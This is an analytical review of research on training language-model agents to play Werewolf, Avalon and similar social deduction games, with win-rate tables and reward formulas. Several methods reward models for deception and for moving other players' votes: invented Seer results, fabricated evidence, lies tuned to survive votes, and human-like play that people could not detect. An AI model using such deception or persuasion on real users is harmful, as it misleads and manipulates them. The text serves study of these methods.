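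The next table compares the agent with others that faced the same third-iteration opponent. Two of these are reduced versions of the first-iteration agent. One uses no fine-tuning and instead draws a latent strategy from the solver's policy, then shows recorded statements of that type to the model as examples. The other skips the solver and trains with DPO on preferences from GPT-3.5.

| Agent | Village | Werewolf |
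|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 16% | 58% |
| ReCon | 16% | 60% |
| 13 fixed moves | 21% | 66% |
| Trained choice among candidates | 25% | 69% |
| LSPO, iteration 1, preferences from GPT-3.5 | 12% | 38% |
| LSPO, iteration 1, no fine-tuning | 15% | 47% |
| LSPO, iteration 1 | 18% | 54% |
| LSPO, iteration 3 | 27% | 73% |

The final LSPO agent had the highest win rate on both sides, but it led the agent that chooses among candidates by only 2 to 4 points, and the reported error ranges overlap widely. After one iteration, LSPO was no better than the prompted agents. It won slightly more often than ReAct as the village and slightly less often as the werewolves. Its advantage depends on repeating the cycle of running the solver and training with DPO.

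The solver's preferences worked better than GPT-3.5's, by 16 points for werewolves and 6 for the village. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025, so this result does not show how they would compare with a stronger model's. Fine-tuning added 7 points for werewolves and 3 for the village. The version without it follows the solver's mix of strategies directly, while the fine-tuned model learned only from rankings. If this difference made the fine-tuned agent more predictable, its better statements seem to have more than made up for it. Xu and colleagues ran these comparisons only for the first iteration, so the results do not show which part produced the larger gains in later iterations.

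The researchers also tested how the initial number of clusters affects the agent in a four-player game with one werewolf, a Seer and two villagers. When they started with one cluster, the werewolf won 13 percent of its games after the first iteration and 24 percent after the third. When they started with three, it won 23 and 25 percent. Starting with too few clusters therefore slowed the agent's improvement but made little difference by the third iteration. The slow start is probably because, with one cluster, the solver has no choice of statements to optimize in the first iteration.

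Changing a setting of DPO, probably *β*, made almost no difference. The werewolf won 25 percent of its games after three iterations with each of the three values. These win rates are low, since the werewolf has to survive only one vote among three players and would survive a random vote two times out of three. The village must therefore have made good use of the discussion, the Seer or both.

### What the clusters show

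To see what the model had learned to say, Xu and colleagues collected statements from 100 games at each iteration, plotted their embeddings and described the clusters. The change in the clusters' contents is more informative than the growth in their number, because the researchers add one cluster per role at each iteration.

In the largest cluster of werewolf statements from the first iteration, speakers try to hide their role or pass for a villager. In a smaller cluster, they claim to be the Seer or the Doctor. In the remaining one, they accidentally reveal that they are werewolves, but this cluster disappears in later iterations. Xu and colleagues' earlier agent could avoid such slips only when GPT-3.5 generated a better candidate, whereas LSPO makes the model less likely to produce them.

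Two kinds of deception take its place. In one cluster, werewolves claim to be the Seer and report invented results. In the other, they defend their partner and direct suspicion at someone else. The model already posed as the Seer in the first iteration, and training added the invented results.

One published exchange shows how this works with three players left. Player 1, the Seer, reports that player 2 is innocent, which leaves player 3 as the werewolf. Player 3 replies that it is the real Seer and has identified player 1 as the werewolf. It adds that vouching for a villager is a safe way to fake the role, and asks why a real Seer would reveal itself so quickly. Player 2 now has to decide whom to believe, and the werewolf has given it a reason to distrust the Seer. The Thinker's table had no column for that kind of argument.

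At first, the Seer's statements form two clusters, one for keeping its role secret and one for revealing it and sharing what it knows. Later, the Seer also directly accuses werewolves it has found, or hides its role while steering the discussion away from players it knows to be innocent. By the third iteration, it asks all villagers to vote together for a player it strongly suspects. This matters because the werewolves always know whom to support, while village players can easily split their votes. The Doctor similarly learns to cooperate by vouching for a player it saved during the night.

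The clusters do not show how often the model uses each strategy or how much each contributes to winning. The solver computes a probability for every latent strategy in every situation. Researchers could compare these probabilities with what the fine-tuned model says, but Xu and colleagues do not report doing so.

Two examples show people trying to throw the agent off. In one, a person playing a villager offers to let the werewolves win if they reveal themselves. The agent, a werewolf, replies that a true villager would never surrender and calls for a vote against the person. In the other, a person talks about the weather and suggests going for a walk, and the agent accuses them of acting suspiciously. Two selected examples are weak evidence of how the agent would do against people over many games.

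A complete game that the village won shows both the strengths and the limits of the agent's teamwork. The Seer revealed its role on the first day, and both werewolves publicly supported it. One of them, player 1, was the first to urge the Doctor to protect the Seer that night. The group voted out the other werewolf, while player 1 voted for an innocent villager. Player 1 then attacked the Seer, but the Doctor had protected it. The next day, the Seer announced that the villager player 1 had voted for was innocent and treated player 1's vote as suspicious. The Doctor revealed its role and agreed with the Seer. One villager did not believe the Doctor and voted with the werewolf, but the village won by three votes to two.

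In a game that the village lost, the werewolves killed the Seer on the first night. The next day, all six survivors talked about the Seer as if it might still be alive. They called for logic and close attention to contradictions, but nobody claimed a role or named a suspect. One villager then joined the two werewolves in voting out the Doctor. After the second night, two werewolves and two villagers remained, which should have ended the game under the published rules. But the log continues with another discussion, in which the two villagers accuse each other and one helps the werewolves vote out the other.

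## Fine-tuning on judged moves from games among many models

LSPO fine-tuned the language model only on statements and needed a solver to rank them. Multi-agent KTO (Ye et al., NeurIPS 2025) trains one model for everything a player does, including votes and night actions. The researchers have different models play each other, mark individual moves as acceptable or unacceptable, and train their model to make acceptable moves more likely. Most marks follow from fixed rules, so the method doesn't need a solver.

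Ye and colleagues think that agents like the Thinker lose too much by separating decisions from language. They draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities. Their model reads the day's speeches as ordinary text, so it can respond to arguments that didn't fit any column in the Thinker's table.

### Imitating experts who explain themselves

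Training starts with behaviour cloning. Seventeen experienced players, some of whom had played over a thousand games or competed in tournaments, annotated 331 games, 278 with nine players and 53 with seven. The 331 games contain 3,759 speeches, 2,698 night actions and 3,875 votes. The Thinker's designers had far more games, but recordings of speech don't show why a player checked or accused someone. Ye and colleagues therefore asked their annotators to write down the reasoning behind each decision.

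The model learns to produce this reasoning before it acts. For a vote, it summarizes the day, gives its reasons and names a player. For a speech, it first lists the role it will present, a label for each other player and the player it will try to get voted out. This plan resembles the Thinker's table, but the same model writes both the plan and the speech, and later training adjusts them together.

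Some of the experts' reasoning explains how to deceive other players. In one annotated game, player 7 is a werewolf who has claimed to be the Seer and accused player 5. The expert explains that a real Seer always votes for a werewolf it has found, so player 7 must vote for player 5 to keep the others' trust. The model is trained on many such explanations before it gets any feedback on whether its own lies work.

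The annotated games supply 12,000 training examples. The researchers added 380 explanations of players' jargon, such as "goldwater" for someone the Seer has cleared, and 372 questions and answers about strategy, including how a werewolf can pose as the Seer. Another 12,000 examples are unrelated to Werewolf. The training data are mostly in Chinese. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 14 and 72 billion weights.

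Imitation copies the experts' mistakes along with their good moves. The next stage is meant to separate the two.

### Learning from single moves

DPO, the method used in LSPO, needs a better and a worse answer to the same situation, but a Werewolf game provides only one answer per situation. Once the Seer has spoken, for example, the game shows how the others react to that speech, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. LSPO filled this gap with its solver's estimates. Ye and colleagues instead use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked as good or bad.

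Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. For an acceptable move *y*, training minimizes

*L* = *λ* · [1 − *S*(*β* · (*r* − *z*))], where *r* = log [*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*)].

For an unacceptable move, *r* and *z* are swapped. *π*, *π*₀ and the S-shaped function *S* have the same meaning as in DPO, so *r* measures how much more likely the move has become during this stage. The reference point *z* measures how far the whole model has moved from its starting version, and *λ* is a weight.

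At the start, *r* and *z* are both zero. Ye and colleagues set *λ* to 0.7 for acceptable moves, so the loss on such a move starts at 0.35. If training makes the move ten times as likely while *z* stays at zero, *r* rises to 2.3 and, with the common setting of *β* = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31. If *z* also rises to 2.3, the loss goes back to 0.35.

Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate the reference point *z* by taking a small batch of examples and matching each situation with the answer from another example. If a model becomes more likely to say "I am the Seer" in every situation, *z* rises together with *r* and the loss does not fall. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn when the claim is appropriate.

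Unacceptable moves have a weight of 1.0. The training set contains 12,000 acceptable and 8,000 unacceptable moves, so the total weights are nearly equal, at 8,400 and 8,000.

The S-shaped function also limits the damage from wrong marks, which are common in Werewolf because a good speech can still get its speaker voted out. Suppose a speech is marked acceptable, but the rest of the data have made it so unlikely that *β* · (*r* − *z*) has fallen to −4. Its effect on the model is then about a fourteenth of what it was at the start. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that training may also ignore correct marks in this way if they are hard to learn from. If a rule makes the same mistake every time, no other examples counteract it, so the model learns the mistake.

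### Who decides what is acceptable

To collect moves, the researchers randomly assigned the roles in each game to models from a pool that included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and several models trained on the expert games. All the moves used for KTO come from games with a Seer, a Witch and a Guard.

Handwritten rules determine the marks for night actions and votes. They also mark speeches, based on how the group voted afterwards, and a strong language model such as GPT-4o checks speeches for factual errors and contradictions. The table gives the main criteria.

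| Move | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves' attack | Hits a player with a special role, from day two | No attack |
| Seer's check | Finds a werewolf | |
| Witch's potions | Saves someone on the first night, or poisons a werewolf from day two | Saves nobody on the first night, or poisons a village player from day two |
| Guard's protection | Covers a special role, from day two | Covers a werewolf |
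| Village player's vote | Helps remove a werewolf | Helps remove a village player, goes to nobody, or differs from the true Seer's vote |
| Werewolf's speech | Speaker survives the vote | Speaker loses the vote or attracts more than half of the villagers' votes |
| Seer's speech | No villager votes for the speaker | Speaker loses the vote or attracts more than half of the villagers' votes |
| Any speech | Fits the known facts | Contradicts a known fact |

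These rules use information the players don't have. A villager's decision to trust a convincing false Seer is marked unacceptable even if the evidence supported it. The Seer's check on the first night is pure luck because no one has spoken yet, but it is still marked acceptable when it finds a werewolf.

Some of the rules can also conflict. When no Seer is present, a villager should vote with the majority of villagers. But if that majority is about to remove an innocent player, the rules make both choices unacceptable, because joining the majority helps eliminate a villager and opposing it splits the vote.

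### One morning, marked for both sides

A published test game shows how the marks would work. Trained models played on the village side, and three people played the werewolves. On the first night, the werewolves attacked their own teammate, player 7, and the Witch saved him.

The next morning, player 4, the real Seer, said briefly that it had checked player 9 and found that player innocent. According to the game log, it had checked player 8. Player 7 then also claimed to be the Seer, vouched for player 8, and told the Guard and the Witch how to use their powers. The Witch found the real Seer's speech too short and preferred player 7's because it considered the Witch's role. Three village players joined the three werewolves in voting out the real Seer. The other three voted for player 7.

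In a training game, the real Seer's speech would be unacceptable because the group voted the speaker out. The fact-checking model should also reject it for naming the wrong player. Player 7's speech would be acceptable because he survived and three of the six village players is not more than half. He had checked nobody, but the others couldn't know that, and player 8 really was innocent.

The fact check therefore still allows werewolves to lie. Ye and colleagues say it covers speeches that contradict the speaker's role, among other things, but this presumably doesn't apply to a werewolf's disguise, or every false role claim would fail. Their list of criteria refers only to observable facts, which favours lies that other players cannot disprove. For example, a werewolf can invent a night check that nobody else saw, but it should not misreport yesterday's vote.

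Training then favours the lies that are less likely to get a werewolf voted out. Suppose werewolves pose as ordinary villagers in 50 speeches and claim to be the Seer in another 50. The group votes out 15 of the players posing as villagers but only 10 of the false Seers. With a weight of 0.7 for speeches whose speaker survives the vote and 1.0 for those whose speaker is voted out, the initial push towards posing as a villager is 0.7 × 35 − 1.0 × 15 = 9.5, and the push towards claiming to be the Seer is 0.7 × 40 − 1.0 × 10 = 18. The two choices compete for the same probability, so training makes false Seer claims more common. If the group had voted out 25 of the false Seers, the push towards that claim would have been 0.7 × 25 − 1.0 × 25 = −7.5, and training would have made it rarer.

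The rule rewards survival, and a werewolf usually survives because the villagers, who want to remove werewolves, have misjudged it or disagree about whom to remove. Although the rule does not check whether a speech is false, it therefore rewards causing misjudgment or disagreement, whether through a false claim, a misleading truth or a vague speech that attracts no attention.

A single mark is a noisy measure of this skill. At most one player leaves at each vote, so when three werewolves are alive, at least two survive whatever they say. One of them may have given a terrible speech on a day when the group was focused on someone else. Over thousands of speeches, better deception should still lead to more acceptable marks.

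### Results against other models

In the main tournament, one model controlled all six village players and another controlled the three werewolves. Each pair of models played 100 games, and each model played the werewolves in 50 of them. The table shows the trained 72B model's results against each opponent and that opponent's average across the tournament.

| Opponent | Trained model's win rate against it | Opponent's average |
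|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 49.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 48.1% |
| Imitation only, 72B | 58% | 54.6% |
| Thinker-style agent | 53% | 55.0% |
| Imitation only, 14B | 51% | 54.7% |

The trained model had the highest average, 61.0 percent. Each model's average includes an even result against itself. Without that result and the easy wins over GPT-4o mini, the trained model's average is 57.8 percent. It was clearly better than GPT-4o, but its results of 53 percent against the Thinker-style agent and 51 percent against the small imitation model are too close to even to show an advantage. These models date from 2024, so the tournament doesn't show how the trained model would do against current ones.

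The Thinker-style agent played well as the village but poorly as the werewolves, which Ye and colleagues attribute to overly aggressive play and contradictory decisions. The larger of the two imitation models made far fewer factual errors in its speeches, but their average win rates were nearly equal.

In another 260 games, the researchers dealt the nine roles at random to different models, so teammates no longer shared weights. The trained model again ranked first, this time by TrueSkill, a rating system for games with teams. It did much better than GPT-4o as the Seer and better than the 72B imitation model as the Guard and the Witch. Mixing the models is a useful check because six identical models on a team may interpret each other unusually well.

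### How training changed play

To see where the improvement came from, the researchers compared the imitation-only and fully trained 72B models in 50 games on each side against GPT-4o. The table covers the games in which the models played the village.

| Behaviour as the village | Imitation only | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a werewolf | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Abstentions | 6.7% | 3.2% |
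| Seer finds a werewolf on the second night | 60.0% | 75.7% |
| Witch saves the victim on the first night | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| Witch poisons a werewolf | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Witch poisons a village player | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| Guard protects a special role | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| Guard protects a werewolf | 9.5% | 2.3% |

Every measure improved, but the marking rules directly reward nearly all of these behaviours, so the table mainly shows that the model learned what it was trained to do.

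The Witch's use of poison is one of the clearer signs of better judgment. If the percentages refer to all 50 games, the fully trained Witch used her poison in 98 percent of them and hit a werewolf in 73 percent of those games, compared with 86 percent and 56 percent for the imitation-only Witch. The Guard's lower error rate is harder to interpret, because the rules penalize a Guard who protects a werewolf but not one who protects nobody. The Guard in the published game protected nobody on the first night.

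The Witch has a perfect record on the first night, but werewolves can exploit how she plays it. Ye and colleagues consider saving the victim the safest choice, because the victim could be the Seer. If werewolves know that the Witch always does this, they can attack their own teammate without risk, which uses up her only healing potion and makes the teammate look like a victim. The human werewolves in the published game did this. The rule rewarded saving the victim every time, though a mix of saving and not saving might be harder to exploit. Prompted werewolves were similarly predictable in their choice of first victim.

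When the fine-tuned model played the werewolves, the researchers measured the mistakes GPT-4o made playing the village. These mistakes are better evidence of deception, because the werewolves' training did not score the actions of GPT-4o's Witch or Guard.

| Behaviour of the GPT-4o village | Against imitation only | Against fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Seer finds a werewolf | 60.4% | 57.4% |
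| Witch poisons a village player | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Guard protects a werewolf | 33.6% | 34.7% |

All four measures moved in the direction expected from better deception, but only the Witch's error rate changed much. Over 50 games, the increase amounts to 24 poisoned village players instead of 16, which could be due to chance. The Witch may also have used her poison more often for other reasons, and the figures don't include how often she poisoned a werewolf. GPT-4o's Guard protected werewolves about a third of the time against both models, close to the rate for a random choice among nine players, so training probably had little room to make the Guard easier to fool.

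A separate test suggests how each stage helped the models read other players. The researchers held back 51 expert games and asked the models to vote and guess roles at the same points as the human players.

| Player | Votes for a werewolf | Abstentions | Correct side guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, no Werewolf training | 66.5% | 0.4% | 63.9% |
| Imitation only, 72B | 71.1% | 5.8% | 79.3% |
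| Fully trained, 72B | 73.8% | 1.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 2.3% | 68.0% |
| Human experts | 76.7% | 4.8% | 76.1% |

Imitation raised accuracy in guessing who was on which side from 63.9 to 79.3 percent, slightly above the experts. KTO did not raise it further. KTO did improve voting, but perhaps only by reducing abstentions. If the voting score counts abstentions as misses, the imitation model was right in 75.5 percent of the votes it cast and the fully trained model in 74.9 percent. The experts voted better than either model even though they guessed sides less accurately, so their advantage must lie in how they turned suspicions into votes.

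### Games against expert players

Fourteen people, each with more than 1,000 games of experience, played against the trained 72B model. In 20 games, the model controlled one whole side and people controlled the other. It won 5 of 10 as the village and 7 of 10 as the werewolves. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is on par with strong human players, although 12 wins in 20 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 39 to 78 percent.

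The village's comeback in the published game is one of these wins. After losing the Seer, the village survived the second night because the Guard protected the Witch. The next day, the Witch apologized for her vote and turned against player 7, and the group voted him out five to three. That night, the Witch poisoned the second werewolf. The last werewolf falsely claimed to be the Guard, but the remaining village players all voted against him.

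The reasoning behind this recovery was uneven. Player 9, a villager, had suspected player 7 from the start because player 7 had described what he would do if he were a werewolf. Player 9 later named all three werewolves correctly. Player 5 was also right about player 7 but wrongly concluded that the Witch was player 7's partner. The Witch changed her mind and voted correctly, but only because she thought player 7 had skipped the attack to frame her, when the werewolves had in fact attacked her.

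In another 30 games, the researchers mixed people with several kinds of AI agent on the same teams. These games had several people and several agents, whereas earlier studies placed one person among agents or one agent among people. The trained model won 61.8 percent of its games, with an error of 8.3 points, and ranked fourth among all players. The people averaged 54 percent. The model's lead is about the size of its error, and its results also depended on its teammates, but it apparently cooperated with people well enough to keep up with them.

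The players, who had not been told that AI was present, also had to judge whether each of the other participants was human. They were right about the trained model 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for GPT-4o, 76.1 percent for the Thinker-style agent and 53.0 percent for the 72B imitation model. Since the imitation model was already hard to detect, most of the human-like style probably came from the experts' speeches, with KTO adding little.

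Ye and colleagues say that the model passed a specialized Turing test because 48.9 percent is below chance. But 50 percent is the right baseline only if people were equally likely to call a player human or AI. If they had mistaken real people for AI only 20 percent of the time, they would still have called the model AI more than twice as often as they did real people. The researchers report accuracy for the four AI agents but not for the human players.

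### Varied opponents and step-wise marks

The researchers tested the parts of their method on the 14B model. In the self-play version, they collected the same number of marked moves, 20,000, from games in which the imitation model played only against itself. In a third version, they marked the moves in the expert recordings instead of playing new games.

| 14B model | Average | Against GPT-4o | Against Thinker-style agent | Against imitation only |
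|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.9% | 56% | 42% | |
| KTO, varied opponents | 53.4% | 63% | 45% | 52% |
| KTO, self-play | 48.3% | 44% | 29% | 62% |
| KTO, no new games | 37.4% | 36% | 31% | 34% |

The self-play model specialized in beating its training partner, the imitation model. It won 62 percent of their games but did worse than the imitation model against GPT-4o and the Thinker-style agent. The model trained with varied opponents improved against all three, but only drew with the self-play model.

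Some of the model's advantage may come from familiarity with its opponents, because GPT-4o was in the training pool. Ye and colleagues also name Claude and the Thinker-style agent when they describe the pool, but omit them from the list in their training details. Few, if any, of the tournament opponents were therefore certain to be new to the model.

Without new games, KTO made the model much worse. One likely reason is that people had made all the judged moves, so the model got no feedback on its own mistakes. The expert games also contain only about 10,300 speeches, actions and votes, roughly half as many moves as the other versions used. In a related test, the 72B model was fine-tuned to imitate only the experts' acceptable moves. It averaged 48.3 percent against a small group of opponents, compared with 50.0 percent for ordinary imitation and 59.3 percent for the full method.

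How the researchers marked the moves made the largest difference among the versions trained on new games. The 14B model averaged 54.5 percent with the step-wise rules, but only 45.8 percent when every move by a winning player was marked acceptable and every move by a losing player unacceptable. The lower result was below the imitation model's 49.6 percent in the same comparison.

The village won the published game, so marking moves by result would approve the three village votes that removed the real Seer. The step-wise rules reject those votes, but they would approve the Witch's decision to save a werewolf on the first night, because the rule doesn't depend on whom she saved.

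The comparison also does not show that learning from wins and losses fails in general. Both versions trained on a fixed collection of games, in which each move appeared once. A method that keeps playing new games as it learns can average over many more results, so luck and teammates' mistakes matter less. Ye and colleagues suggest that such online reinforcement learning might perform better than their own method.

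### A game with the Hunter

The step-wise rules name specific roles, so the training may not carry over fully to other versions of the game. To test this, the researchers replaced the Guard with the Hunter, who can shoot another player when leaving the game. The Thinker-style agent could not take part because its policy had learned only the version with the Guard.

The trained 72B model averaged 56.3 percent in this tournament, practically the same as GPT-4o's 56.0 percent. GPT-4o won 54 percent of their direct games. In the original version, the trained model had an 11-point lead.

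Its lead over the 72B imitation model shrank less, from 6.4 points in the original game to 5.6. The two tournaments had slightly different opponents, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of what the model learned from KTO does not depend on the Guard. The 14B model also did better with KTO, averaging 53.3 percent compared with 49.3 without it.

The Hunter was new to the model only in the KTO stage, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a new role. Of the 331 expert games used for imitation, 134 included a Hunter, so the model had already been trained on experts' play in that role and their explanations of their choices. The test therefore does not show how the model would handle a role it had never encountered.

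## Rewarding wins compared with rewarding role inference and influence on votes

When Ye and colleagues trained their model on recorded moves labelled by which side won, it got worse. They suggested that training on wins and losses might work better if the model kept playing new games as it learned. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried this *online* training in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), rewarding the model for winning, inferring hidden roles and influencing votes. A different team, also cited as Zhang and colleagues, built CaM-Wolf, whose reasoning model learned from 3,000 speaking turns in recorded games.

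### One trained player among fixed models

In the first experiment, the model in training played one seat, and fixed, ordinary language models played the others. The trained model's role varied from game to game, so it learned both to hide as a werewolf and to find werewolves. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost. The researchers ran this experiment in six hidden-role games.

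In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the reward averaged about 0.52 and finished close to where it began. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. Secret Hitler had the highest average, 0.61. In that game, elections and new laws give players evidence about who is on which side.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Werewolf player discovered some useful ways to accuse and vote, but that these did not make its play reliable. The peak reward of 0.88 may also have been luck. Several of the reported rewards, including 0.88 and 0.38, are multiples of one eighth rounded to two decimals, which would fit averages over only eight games. A player with an even chance of winning wins at least seven of eight games 3.5 percent of the time, so a run with 100 such averages should contain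 three or four peaks this high. Changing roles add more noise, because werewolves usually win more often than villagers. The curve shows no lasting improvement, but it is only weak evidence that the model gained a skill and then lost it.

### The credit-assignment problem

The researchers blame the difficulty of working out which of many actions caused a result, known as the *credit-assignment problem*. Their training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model play several games under the same or similar conditions and compares the rewards. Each game's *advantage* is

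*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *R* is the game's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes everything the model wrote in a game more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model plays a villager in four games and wins two of them, so *μ* and *σ* are both 0.5. In one of the losses, it named both werewolves correctly, but its teammates believed a false Seer. In one of the wins, it helped vote out the real Seer, but the Witch later poisoned the last werewolf. The loss has an advantage of −1 and the win +1. Training therefore discourages the correct accusation and encourages the vote against the Seer.

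When only wins are rewarded, good moves should still receive a higher average reward over enough games. But if a correct accusation raises the village's chance of winning from 30 to 36 percent, the model would have to play about 490 games with the accusation and 490 without it before the expected difference in win rate was twice its standard error. A reward for the accusation itself would distinguish the two cases in a single game.

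Rewarding only wins can be enough to train an agent when the result depends mainly on one decision. In Avalon, if the spies fail to stop the missions, one of them, the Assassin, can still win the game by identifying Merlin, an opponent with secret information. In one version of the experiment, the trained player always had the same role and was again rewarded only for winning. The Assassin improved steadily, while Merlin and two other roles stayed erratic. During the missions, the trained Assassin often just agreed briefly with the others, since only its final guess mattered much.

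### Rewards for inferring roles

To reward role inference directly, the researchers gave the model part of a game and had it name the werewolves. They score such a list with

F1 = 2 × correct names / (names given + actual werewolves).

With three werewolves, a player who names two suspects and gets one right scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. If the question has a single answer, such as one player's role, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The reward is the average score over all the guesses in a game.

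Qwen2.5-7B's score in Werewolf rose about 19 percentage points, from 0.46 to 0.65, and the four other models also improved. In a separate check with four random seeds, the gains ranged from 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is reliable but its size is not. A villager who guesses at random which two of the five other players are werewolves scores 0.4 on average. Two of the models started below that, at about 0.29, so part of their gain may come from learning to give a usable answer.

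Most of the improvement came on later days. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day, from 0.38 to 0.68 on the second and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. Before training, the model's score fell from day to day even though it had more evidence, whereas after training it rose. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to combine evidence as it accumulates. Simple rules could explain some of the improvement, for example that a player who dies at night is probably innocent because werewolves rarely kill each other.

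### Rewards for influencing votes

A program can check a model's guess about roles immediately, but it can judge a persuasive speech only by what other players do next. The researchers tested a reward for influencing votes in One Night Ultimate Werewolf by training the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf side. During the discussion, the Minion chooses a target other than the werewolf and earns more reward when the other players' votes concentrate on that target and avoid the werewolf. The paper describes this reward in words but gives no formula.

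The table shows each model's role-inference score in Werewolf before and after training, and the Minion's gains from the first 20 training steps to the last 20. The researchers trained the two skills separately.

| Model | Role inference | Votes for the Minion's target | Wins for the Minion's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 to 0.65 | +11.8 | +16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 to 0.65 | +3.2 | +6.1 |
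| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 to 0.44 | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.29 to 0.50 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.29 to 0.38 | +28.7 | +48.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report the Minion's gains with a percent sign. These gains are probably in percentage points, the unit they use for the same comparison in role inference, but they do not specify.

DeepSeek-7B improved least at inferring roles and most at influencing votes, so a model that learns one skill easily may not learn the other. The smallest gains in votes, 2 or 3 points for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-14B, could be due to chance, because the gain varied from 7.0 to 26.3 points across four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B.

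The Minion can also earn some of this reward without influencing anyone, because it chooses its own target and can learn to name a player the others already suspect. The large increase in wins for DeepSeek-7B suggests that its speeches did change votes, but the smaller gains are harder to interpret.

A test in Avalon avoids this problem. The other players vote on a proposed team twice, once without the trained player's message and once after reading it. The reward depends on whether the second vote produces the result the trained player is aiming for, and on how many votes moved in that direction. All five models improved by 10.6 to 21.3 on the same scale.

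The method in *The Stackelberg Speaker* rewards influence before any vote takes place. At each turn, a language model writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that it would not. A fixed copy of Qwen2.5-72B then stands in for the next player. The reward for an utterance is

*R* = Σ log *P*(wanted reply) − Σ log *P*(unwanted reply),

where *P* is the probability that the stand-in gives that reply after the utterance. Making one wanted reply twice as likely adds log 2, or about 0.69. The trained part is a model with 7 billion weights that rewrites another agent's drafts. It learned from 4,000 turns in recorded games, so training required no new ones. The researchers then tested it in 500 games among randomly mixed agents. Rewriting the LSPO agent's speeches raised its win rate from 24.9 to 29.1 percent as the village and from 72.8 to 84.2 percent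 as the werewolves.

This reward depends on the stand-in's replies, so it measures real persuasion only to the extent that other players react as Qwen2.5-72B does. It also doesn't account for whether the speaker's aims are mistaken, so a villager who wrongly suspects the Seer gets as much reward for turning the next player against the Seer as for turning that player against a werewolf.

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already combined rewards for listening and speaking in a game based on Among Us, in which four crewmates try to find one imposter. After each message, the program prompts every crewmate to say whom it would vote for. Listening training minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a crewmate gives to the true imposter. The speaking reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities,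 so a message that moves three crewmates from 0.3 to 0.5 earns 0.6. Crewmates trained this way won about twice as often as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the listening part accounted for most of the improvement. But when all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking, leaving only the imposter to speak, and everyone voted against it. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate fixed. When they then trained crewmates and imposters against earlier versions of each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent. The speaking reward did not require honesty, and crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter.

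### Influence without inference

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two skills without training, by changing only the prompts. One prompt had village players write down their beliefs about hidden roles, and another had them plan how to affect the other players. The table shows how often the village won at Werewolf.

| Model | Neither prompt | Inference only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
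| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Every model did best with both prompts. With the influence prompt alone, Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21 to 12 percent. The researchers attribute this to villagers coordinating better around wrong suspects and so eliminating innocent players more efficiently. This is plausible, but Qwen3-4B was the only one of the five models that did worse, and if each figure comes from 100 games, the drop of 9 percentage points is less than twice its standard error.

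Combining the prompts in Qwen3-4B gives stronger evidence that the skills depend on each other. Adding the influence prompt alone lowered the model's win rate by 9 points, but adding it when the model already had the inference prompt raised the rate by 4.

### Training the whole village side

In the final experiments, a single trained model controlled every player on one side. In Werewolf, this was the village. Each player saw only what its role allowed, but all of them shared the same weights, so one game supplied training examples from several roles. The reward was

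*R* = *λ*₁ · *R*(inference) + *λ*₂ · *R*(influence) + *λ*₃ · *R*(events) − *λ*₄ · *P*(format) − *λ*₅ · *P*(leaks).

The inference term is the average score for guessing roles. The influence term measures how often other players follow the speaker in trying to vote out a werewolf. The events term covers other useful results, such as removing a werewolf or protecting a teammate. The last two terms penalize answers in the wrong format and illegally disclosing secret information. The paper does not give values for the weights *λ*₁ to *λ*₅.

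The researchers left winning out of this reward because including it had made training unstable in preliminary runs, and they used the win rate only to measure progress. In the nine-player game, the village's win rate rose from about 10 percent to 95 percent or more. In a six-player game, it rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent. In Avalon, one trained side's win rate rose from almost zero to between 65 and 75 percent.

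In the nine-player game, role inference improved early and then fluctuated, while wins and influence on votes kept rising. The later gains may therefore have come mostly from players voting together and less from better guesses about who the werewolves were.

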